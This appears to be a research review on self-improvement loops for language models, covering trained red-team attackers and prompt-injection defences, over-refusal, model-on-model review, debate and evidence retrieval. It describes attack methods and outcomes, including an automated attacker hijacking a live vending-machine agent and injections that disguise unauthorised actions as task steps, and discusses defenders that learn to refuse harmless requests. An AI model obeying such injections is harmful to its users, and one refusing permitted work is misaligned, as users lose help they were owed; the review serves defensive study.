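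One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections. This last result shows that training fixed the weaknesses GPT-Red could find. Because the model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a different attacker.

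### Why a trained attacker narrows

A trained attacker tends to settle on a few methods that work, which leaves much of the system untested. The usual reward encourages this. For each goal, the attacker writes a group of attacks, and attack *i* earns

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attack succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Training then compares each attack with the rest of its group. Its group-relative advantage is

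$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \eta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the attack's wording more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If three of the successes use the same trick and the fourth uses a new one, all four get the same 1.73, with no bonus for novelty. The familiar trick therefore receives three times as much reinforcement in total. In the next round the attacker uses it more often, so it probably accounts for even more of the successes.

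Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed this process for 24 iterations. In each one, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Tava compared three arms: one trained the defender along with the attacker, one kept the defender frozen, and one trained both but halved the attacker's learning rate. To measure diversity, Tava used a language model to represent each attack as a vector and computed the average distance between attacks on the same request. A value of 1 means that the attacker is as varied as before training.

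| Arm | Diversity retained, iteration 12 | Diversity retained, iteration 24 | Attacks that succeeded, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender trained too | 0.891 | 0.552 | 83.7% |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67.3% |
| Defender trained too, attacker learning at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53.4% |

Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. By the last iterations of the first arm, over 80% of the training attacks opened with the same four words. The attacker's success rate rose from 50% at iteration 12 to 83.7% at iteration 24, so someone who watched only that rate would have seen the attacker improve.

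Each arm had only one random seed, so the gap at iteration 12 could partly be luck. The first two arms had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversity scores already differed by 0.16. The narrowing itself is better supported. In an earlier study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava trained both sides with three different seeds, and the attackers retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their diversity.

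The evidence against the reward is indirect but fairly strong. In all 72 updates from the earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. In the new arms, attacks that most resembled a previous success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than the others. But Tava never tested the reward directly by changing it. Longer attacks also account for some of the measured decline.

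### Keeping the attacks varied

Making the attacker's word choice more random doesn't seem to diversify its attacks much. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods. One slightly increased diversity but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording unpredictable but left the dominant strategy in place. An attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways, so the remedy probably has to reward different strategies.

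Padmakumar and colleagues collected a reference set of attacks from the untrained model, then added a diversity reward for attacks that differed from that set. In one configuration, this slightly lowered the attacker's success on the kinds of goal used in training, but it raised success on new kinds and made the successful attacks more varied. That trade-off suits a self-improvement loop, since the purpose is to find unfamiliar failures.

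The result was fragile, though. When the same reward was added to the configuration that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. Each result came from a single run. In principle, an attacker could also earn the reward by repeating one unfamiliar trick, because the reward measures how much new attacks differ from old ones rather than from each other.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding attacks that differ from the attacker's own recent strategies and adding attacks from other sources to the defender's training, but they tested neither. OpenAI's use of many defenders might also help, and the company argues that stronger defenders force GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks. In Tava's experiment, a changing defender only delayed the attacker's loss of diversity, but that defender was a single small model with brief updates. Until a remedy proves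 reliable, it makes sense to track the diversity of attacks as well as their success, and to use more than one attacker.

### Protection against unfamiliar attacks

Retraining would be of limited use if it stopped only the attacks in the training set. To test whether it also stopped others, Chen and colleagues generated training attacks with one search method, making up to 240 attempts per example, and then attacked the finished model with three other methods. These methods succeeded on 7% to 12% of the test cases, compared with 85% to 95% against an 8-billion-parameter model with the older Meta-SecAlign defence, which had trained only on simple fixed attacks.

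For one attack method, adding stronger attacks to the training cut the success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and changing the training target cut it further, to 12.3%. The training took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. Chen and colleagues then reused the same attacks to train a 27-billion-parameter model. On agent tasks unlike those in training, an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the older defence. The model also resisted instructions written on images, although all its training attacks were text.

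Two other studies support the same conclusion. *CoDeL* (2026) tested a defender, without further training, on two sets of attacks that adapted to it. The attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time in the first set and 12.4% in the second. The best competing defence let through 18.9% of the first set. *ToolHazard* (2026) trained a model on three attack strategies and tested it on three others, where it did nearly as well as a model trained on all six. The study did not test naturally occurring attacks.

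These tests mostly varied how the attacker found or worded a hidden instruction. Protection seems weaker when the style of attack changes more. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender against their strongest attacker, and the success rate of one standard set of attacks fell from 23.7% to 1.7%. On DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suspect the second drop was smaller because their attacker produced a narrow range of attacks.

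The attacks that still worked on Chen and colleagues' model often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 such attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

### What human attackers find

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had let through fewer than 10% of automated attacks. However, the humans could hold a conversation with the model, while the automated attacks had only one message, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from human ingenuity and how much from the extra turns.

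Automated attackers have since learned to use several turns, and on some tests they now outperform people. OpenAI compared one such attacker, GPT-Red, with human red-teamers on prompt-injection scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also took control of a live vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, cutting prices and cancelling another customer's order.

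These totals don't reveal whether people found anything that GPT-Red missed. Even if the people's successes were few, they would be valuable if they fell among the 16% of scenarios where GPT-Red failed. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red-teamers alongside GPT-Red, but it gives no count of the failures that only they found. A team that uses both kinds of attacker can keep such a count and see whether its human testers still add anything. (Reviewers who judge a system's values or reasoning do a different job, which a later section covers.)

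### When a system learns to refuse too much

A system can become harder to attack by doing less. For example, it might reject any document that contains an instruction, even a harmless one that its user wants it to follow. In a self-improvement loop, this is overcorrection, because the system has learned a broader lesson than the objection supported.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing harmless requests into the defender's training. On attacks, the defender's reward was 1 minus a score for how far it had complied. On harmless requests, the reward was a score for helpfulness, so refusing everything would have earned nothing there.

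Whether this worked depends on the test. Before training, the model answered 95.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions that merely sound dangerous. After training against the stronger attacker, it answered 93.6%, while a competing method with better protection against DAN answered 81.2%. But on another set of harmless requests, Bullwinkel and colleagues' model went from answering 99.2% to 88.8%. With a weaker attacker, it fell only to 95.6%. The stronger attacker thus produced a safer model that also refused more harmless requests, and a tester who used only XSTest would have missed most of the increase in refusals.

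Adversarial training doesn't always weaken a model's ordinary abilities. Chen and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model averaged 89.1% on six tests of ordinary ability after training, compared with 88.9% before. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected. Still, some frontier models appear to have become less useful. On a benchmark of harmless agent tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 83.3%, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals.

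### Writing tests that break code

The same approach works outside security. One model writes a program, and another writes tests meant to break it. Each test pairs an input with the correct output. Suppose a program finds the median by sorting a list and taking the item just past the halfway point. This works for lists with an odd number of items, so a few casual tests may pass. An adversarial tester would try an even-length list such as 1, 2, 3 and 10, for which the program returns 3 instead of the correct median, 2.5.

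Running a program shows what it does, but the tester must still know the right answer. If it expects the wrong output, it will reject a correct program as well as a faulty one. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found a trade-off between choosing inputs that expose bugs and predicting the correct outputs for those inputs. Difficult inputs are good at exposing bugs, but the tester is also likely to get their outputs wrong.

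They trained models to do both parts of the job and added two safeguards for debugging. The tester works out each expected output several times and takes the most common answer. When the programming model edits its code, the system checks the edit against several tests and undoes it if it doesn't help. On the harder of two debugging benchmarks, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 12 points over other ways of generating tests with a model. Repeated sampling can't correct an answer that the tester consistently gets wrong, so a slow but trustworthy reference program is a better source of expected outputs where one exists.

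Finding an input that makes a program fail is also a separate skill from writing a correct program. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models incorrect programs from programming contests, for which people had already found such inputs. OpenAI's o3-mini, which could run code while it searched, found one for fewer than 9% of the programs, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve up to 48% of the problems. Current models are much stronger, so the 9% figure is out of date, but a developer should still test how well a model breaks programs before using it as the adversary.

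## Having another model review the work

Many errors, such as a wrong default setting in a tutorial or a contradiction in a plan, don't cause a failure that a program can detect. Another model can read the work and list what looks wrong. But its objections are opinions, whereas a successful attack demonstrates a failure. The value of these objections depends on which model does the review, what material it is given, and how often it objects to something correct.

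### A fresh session or a different model

The easiest reviewer to set up is the same model in a new session that doesn't show how it made the work. This method, called fresh-context review, can remove much of a model's tendency to defend its own draft. Khullar and colleagues asked models to write code patches and rate them for correctness, then calculated the probability that a working patch received a higher rating than a failing one. The probability was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new session, 0.92 when it did so in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not cause the bias, so the separate conversation seems to matter more than hiding who wrote the patch.

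A new session doesn't change what the model knows, though. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a new session and without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A model that accepts half of the comparable errors from others would accept 70% of its own at the lower figure and 90% at the higher one.

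Jin and colleagues also ran these reviews in a loop, where the model used each verdict to revise its answer. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the reviewer's approval. At most 6% had been corrected. The models had about eight billion parameters or fewer, so the rates may not apply to larger ones.

In cross-model review, a different model checks the work, usually one from another developer. In the 37-model study described earlier, Lu and colleagues found larger gains when a model checked answers from another model family than when it checked its own answers or those from its own family. Stronger models were lenient towards their own mistakes but better at checking other families' answers. The gains shrank as the two models' answers became more similar.

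### An experiment with 900 reviews

*When Does a Second Model Help?* compared both kinds of reviewer on the same work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each of the 30, including a false fact, an internal contradiction and a missing function. Ten review arrangements each covered all 30 pieces three times, for 900 sessions.

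A program matched the reviewers' findings to the 150 planted errors. In the table, precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that a review found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
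| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6, original session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Request and work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
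| Opus 4.6, second review in original session | Whole conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the second review in the original session differed significantly from the fresh-context review that saw just the work. GPT-5.4's higher score could be due to chance.

The case for using an outside model is that it found errors that Opus's own review missed. In the first run, Opus's fresh-context review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 errors in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh-context reviews by Opus together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 points has a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 22 points.

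GPT-5.4 may have helped because it differed from Opus or because it was a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete records, one review from each model found 82 of 145 errors, and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference isn't significant, so using GPT-5.4 for both reviews might have worked about as well. Opus and GPT-5.4 also didn't miss errors independently. They shared 35 findings, but independent reviewers would have shared about 24 and found about 96 errors together.

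The results also depended on the kind of work. On code, Opus's fresh-context review scored an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when it saw the request. On tutorials, Opus scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%, and all six arrangements with outside reviewers beat all four with Opus. The study suggests that Opus shares an understanding of the code's structure with its author, and that outside models bring different expectations about a document's completeness and consistency. It did not test either explanation.

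The numbers should be treated as provisional. One model wrote everything, and work by another model might benefit from different reviewers. Opus's fresh-context reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors in the three runs, and the headline comparison uses the highest of these counts. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews found 30% to 43%.

The automatic matching is another weakness. It could credit a finding that named the right line but described the wrong problem, and it counted reports of real but unplanted errors as false positives. All the texts were in Korean, and the program looked for Korean keywords, but Opus wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-context reviews in English in the first run. The program may have missed some of Opus's correct findings, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

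On older data from another benchmark, a mixed pair of reviewers detected only 0.5 percentage points more faulty responses than the model that wrote them did by reviewing them twice (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). Where the outside reviewer caught more errors, it also rejected more correct responses, so it may have been stricter rather than noticing different things.

### How capable the reviewer must be

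A weak outside model can be worse than no outside model. In the 900-session experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost model, scored no higher than Opus reviewing its own work in the original session. Its findings were the most precise of any reviewer's, but it missed at least three-quarters of the planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as Opus in a new session. This ranking is suggestive at best, because the experiment tested only one outside model at each level of capability, and GPT-5.4 was also newer than the other two.

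A reviewer may not need to be as strong as the author, because finding an error can be easier than avoiding one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. People marked each step right or wrong, and the models then judged the same steps. On nearly all the problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly.

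If 70% of the steps are right, a reviewer that approves everything judges 70% of them correctly. The result therefore shows that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones, but not that they caught most of the wrong ones.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) tested a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models, varying how much computation the reviewer could use. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the known serious bugs. Limiting computation reduced its performance more on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it couldn't measure errors that this line of models always misses.

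### What the reviewer should see

Fresh-context review works by withholding the conversation from the reviewer, and a team could also withhold the original request. The reviewer would then have to judge the work on its own merits instead of checking off requirements. In the 900-session experiment, withholding the request raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 by 3.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.2, and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged. The study did not test these differences for significance, and Flash's gain falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions are counted as reviews that found nothing.

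The average also combines opposite effects on different tasks. When the reviewer couldn't see the request, GPT-5.4's score fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. Code usually has to meet a specification, and a reviewer that can't see it can't object that the code solves the wrong problem. For code, at least, showing the reviewer the request seems better.

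Withholding the answer itself is less useful than it might seem. Jin and colleagues took answers they knew were wrong and had the same model solve each question again without seeing its earlier answer. It gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

They had more success with a narrower question. Their method, MirageCheck, works on answers that the reviewer has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again in a new session, without seeing the original answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
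2. A new session of the model receives only the image and this question, and records what it sees.
3. The model compares that observation with both answers, in random order. The original answer keeps its approval only if the observation supports it.

For example, if one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the new session only has to report which side the shadow is on. MirageCheck lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged without seeing the answer. However, this kind of check also rejects some correct answers. In an earlier trial of the idea, it caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and rejected 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

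Reviewers also do better when they can examine the evidence themselves. Trębacz and colleagues compared a reviewer that saw only the changed lines of code with one that could search the whole repository and run the program. The second caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A sensible default is therefore to give the reviewer the request, the surrounding material and a way to check suspected problems, but not the author's reasoning.

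### False objections from outside models

An outside model can mistake gaps in its own knowledge for errors in the work. Suppose a tutorial uses a command that appeared after the reviewer's training data ended. The reviewer may object that no such command exists. If the system accepts this objection, it will store a lesson against using a command that works.

In the 900-session experiment, the outside reviewers produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. A keyword search attributed 187 of them, or 9.4%, to gaps or biases in the reviewer's training. In 136 of these, the reviewer had flagged a feature or tool as non-existent. Nobody checked this classification by hand, so the share is a rough estimate. The share was highest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 13% when it saw the request and 10% when it didn't.

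The reviewer's own severity ratings are little help in finding such mistakes. Outside reviewers rated 55% of their false positives as major or critical, compared with 28% for Opus. A loop should therefore not accept an objection because the reviewer calls it serious. Objections that something doesn't exist are at least easy to test, by running the command or opening the current documentation. (What it costs to check false objections is a matter for a later section.)

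### One pass or several

Asking the same session for a second review is a poor use of that review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which supplied the Opus data for the 900-session experiment, found that a second review in the original session did significantly worse than a review in a new one. The prompt for the second review asked Opus to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, which may have led it to object to things that were correct. In another of Song's studies, an extra round of review produced 62% more false positives without finding more of the errors.

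Additional separate reviews find more errors, but the returns fall quickly. In the first run of the 900-session experiment, a second fresh-context review by Opus found 8 errors beyond the 56 that Opus had already found, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 29. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87. All three models missed the remaining 63 errors, and more reviews of the same kind would probably miss most of them too.

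### Separate reviews or a discussion

Several reviewers can work separately or read and respond to one another's views. In the usual form of debate, each model answers a question alone, reads the others' answers, then revises its own for one or more rounds before a final vote. A fair test of whether discussion helps must compare debate with another use of the same computing power, such as a vote among a larger number of answers written separately.

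Most of the apparent benefit of communication between models disappears against stronger baselines. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of systems in which models communicate. The communicating system beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it had no advantage over several separate answers. On average, communicating systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines with multiple answers or matched budgets. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%. The first round of the debate had already produced five separate answers, so voting on those would have been more accurate than continuing the debate.

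The arithmetic of self-revision also explains why discussion can hurt. In a simple model from *PACE*, each round repairs a constant share *R* of the wrong answers and spoils a constant share *H* of the right ones, so the agents' accuracy moves towards

$$p^* = \frac{R}{R + H}$$

If *R* is 30% and *H* is 10%, accuracy moves towards 75%. Debate then helps a group that starts at 60% and harms one that starts at 90%.

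These averages mostly concern copies of one model, and debate between different models might be more productive. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) recommended mixing models for this reason. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested the idea more strictly in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They formed 80 teams of three different models, gave each team three rounds of debate, and compared the results with a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models. The debates reached 88.4% accuracy and the votes 89.4%. This small deficit appeared again with a second set of questions.

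Mixing different models helped, but voting provided that benefit without any discussion. Debating teams of weaker models sometimes beat their best member by ten points or more, but votes among the same models did so more often. Nearly all the improvement during debate came from the first exchange of answers, after which accuracy stayed flat. With copies of a single model, debate was about as accurate as voting but used 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write, because each agent reread the discussion. Giving the copies different personalities made them less accurate.

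Discussion can also suppress disagreement. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among copies of a 32-billion-parameter model with letting each copy revise its answer alone. On hard mathematics problems, debate scored 58.6% and separate revision scored 63.0%, although debate used about three times as many tokens. No team changed its answer to any problem between the second and third rounds. This was a preliminary test with three runs of 100 problems. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), however, debate narrowly beat voting on average, though many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

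In principle, discussion can add information when each model has seen different evidence. *PACE* tests this with a task in which an open model had to combine facts divided among several agents. Debate did worse than choosing among the four options at random, so models with different evidence may not share it or use it well.

Most of this research tested small open models on questions with one correct answer. Nobody has shown that the results carry over to frontier models listing defects in a long document, where one reviewer's remark could prompt another reviewer to look somewhere new. For now, it makes more sense to collect the reviews separately, so that an objection raised by only one reviewer reaches the loop before discussion with the others can lead that reviewer to drop it.

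### Critics trained for the job

A good critic has to recognise a wrong answer and explain the error in a way that helps the author. The experiment with hints showed that a model can have one ability without the other. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a separate critic model for both, using two stages of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's trained code reviewer has been used far more. By October 2025, it was checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a day. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so OpenAI trained it to be less likely to comment on trivial or imagined problems, even though this made it miss some real ones.

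That balance may be wrong for a self-improvement loop. Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer that engineers see from the automated checks OpenAI uses to train its code-writing models. The training checks can use extra information about the task, and they can be allowed to raise too many objections because missing an error matters more in training. But a model trained too hard against an oversensitive check may become overly cautious. A loop can use an oversensitive reviewer more safely if something else tests the reviewer's objections before the system learns from them.

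OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as its code writer, so the two may miss the same errors. When Codex had written the whole pull request, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a change, compared with 53% when a person had written it. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective in both cases. But these percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't measure how many errors both the writer and the reviewer missed.

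According to Anthropic, its code review tool has several agents examine a change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem, and then checks their findings against how the code behaves. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The real rate of false objections could be higher, since busy engineers may ignore wrong comments without marking them.

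GitHub's coding agent has a reviewer called Rubber Duck, which uses a model from a different developer than the agent's main model and comments on the agent's plans and code at important points in a task. GitHub reports that adding Rubber Duck to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. The comparison was with Sonnet working alone, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from using a different model or just from having a second review. At first only Claude sessions had an outside reviewer, but in May GitHub added a Claude reviewer for sessions led by a GPT model (GitHub, 2026).

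### When nobody in the team is responsible

Adding reviewers to a team of agents can fail because an agent that notices a problem may leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight programmers.

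The team's programs caught fewer cases. Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a safety score 59 percentage points lower in a team than as a single agent. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and at most 5 points for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone or on one team task was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved on another team task.

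Review did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety was no more dependable. The next table shows how much other changes raised the safety score compared with the plain team, in percentage points across all five models.

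| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the finished system, and could change any file. On the sepsis task, having a lead was enough for the team to match a single agent. On the recommender, a lead alone helped little, and the team needed the written specification as well. In a third set of tasks, writing business proposals, an independent ethics lead also brought Opus 4.1's team above the single agent.

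To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete sepsis program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a well-supported explanation for the sepsis gap and at best a partial one for the recommender gap. The researchers did not experimentally assign the behaviours, so other differences between runs could explain part of the link.

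The safety score rewards caution as well as attention, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case. The written specification seems to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious. The sepsis results still show a weakness in ordinary peer review. Each reviewer checked one part of the work, and the failure appeared only when someone ran all of it together. A loop with several reviewers should give one of them the job of testing the finished work and the authority to act on what it finds.

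## Retrieving evidence that contradicts the system

A reviewing model can base its objections only on what it already knows or can work out from the material it is given. A retrieved document can supply a fact that neither the author nor the reviewer knows, which is probably why retrieval corrected a self-graded memory much better than any model judge in the comparison described earlier. But when a system searches for evidence against its own beliefs, it usually writes the queries, picks which results to read and interprets them, so a mistaken belief can distort every step.

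### The tendency to look for support

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. He asked them to discover it by proposing other triples, and told them whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fitted, and grow more confident. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that this guess was wrong. Only six people got the rule right on their first announcement. For every triple that fitted their current guess, they had proposed 1.79 that broke it, compared with 0.24 for the people whose first announcement was wrong. Psychologists call the preference for supporting evidence confirmation bias.

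*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with eleven language models, counting three Qwen models twice because they ran with and without reasoning. Each model played 80 games with up to 45 tests per game. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of their games, and those that tested against their guesses more often tended to succeed more often.

Two prompts borrowed from research on people raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%. With the first, the model had to take a property of its last triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. With the second, it had to look for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement, with triples labelled "DAX" or "MED" instead of right or wrong. Those averages match the results for the six models that reasoned before answering. For the other five, the first prompt raised the rate from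 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

A test that fits a guess can still refute it. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", the triple 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but breaks the rule. Reasoning also helped in ways other than increasing the share of tests that didn't fit the guess. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched it on for Qwen3-32B, the model found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, although its ratio of tests that didn't fit its guess to tests that did fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

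### Putting the draft answer into the query

A system that has drafted an answer can search for that answer as well as for the question. Huang and Deng (2026), in *CounterRefine*, built a simple version for short factual questions:

1. The system searches the web with the question and drafts an answer from up to five snippets of text.
2. It searches again with the question, then with the question plus the draft answer. For questions about people, places, dates or numbers, it also searches for the draft answer alone.
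3. A model reads all the snippets and either keeps the draft or proposes a revision, citing a snippet that supports it.
4. A program rejects any revision that cites no evidence, has the wrong form for the question or shares too few words with the cited snippet. In that case, the draft stands.

When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the system drafted the answer "Collin Roesler". It then searched again using the question, the question with Roesler's name, and the name alone. These searches found a list of winners that named Annick Bricaud for 2018, and the system changed its answer.

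Huang and Deng tested the method on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each. Compared with stopping after the first step, the method raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. In the full Claude run, it helped 180 answers and harmed 8.

In the earlier formula for self-revision, the method's repair rate *R* was about 11.5% and its spoiling rate *H* about 0.3%. This makes it much safer than asking a model to reconsider, which spoiled 19.1% of right answers in the Llama example. But it left about eight in nine failures unrepaired.

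The harmful changes mostly came from evidence about a related but different fact. When asked who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India, the system correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, in its draft. It then switched to the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, because the new snippets discussed the government behind the appointment. In another case, an unreliable timeline led the system to move a boxer's wedding from 1999 to 2000. The word-overlap check can't catch such errors, because the wrong answer does appear in the cited text.

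It is unclear how much of the gain comes from putting the draft into the query. On 300 questions from another benchmark, HotpotQA, searching again with only the original question did exactly as well as the full method. But that test could hardly have shown a difference, because each question came with a small fixed set of paragraphs and the first search could already keep up to ten of them. Huang and Deng did not run the comparison on SimpleQA, where the second round also had more snippets and an extra model call.

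### Training a retriever to find contradictions

Most search tools for language models compare passages by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is high when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. This finds passages on the same subject, but it can't distinguish agreement from disagreement. Suppose one of a system's claims is that a town had 1,200 residents in 2010. A paraphrase of that claim and a sentence giving the number as 1,400 would both score as very similar to it.

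More training on similarity doesn't solve the problem. To rank the 1,400 sentence first, the retriever would have to place it close to both the original belief and the paraphrase, since it contradicts both. The belief and its paraphrase would then be close to each other, so the paraphrase would rank highly too.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseCL*, add a second score for how two passages differ. A contradiction should change one fact and leave the rest alone, whereas a paraphrase changes many details of wording slightly. They train an embedding model so that the difference between a passage and its contradiction is concentrated in a few numbers. For a difference *x* with *D* numbers, they measure the concentration as

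$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{D} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{D} - 1}$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. With four numbers, the difference (2, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 and the difference (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The retriever ranks passages by cosine similarity plus a weighted *H*. The first part finds passages on the same subject, and the second favours those that differ on one point.

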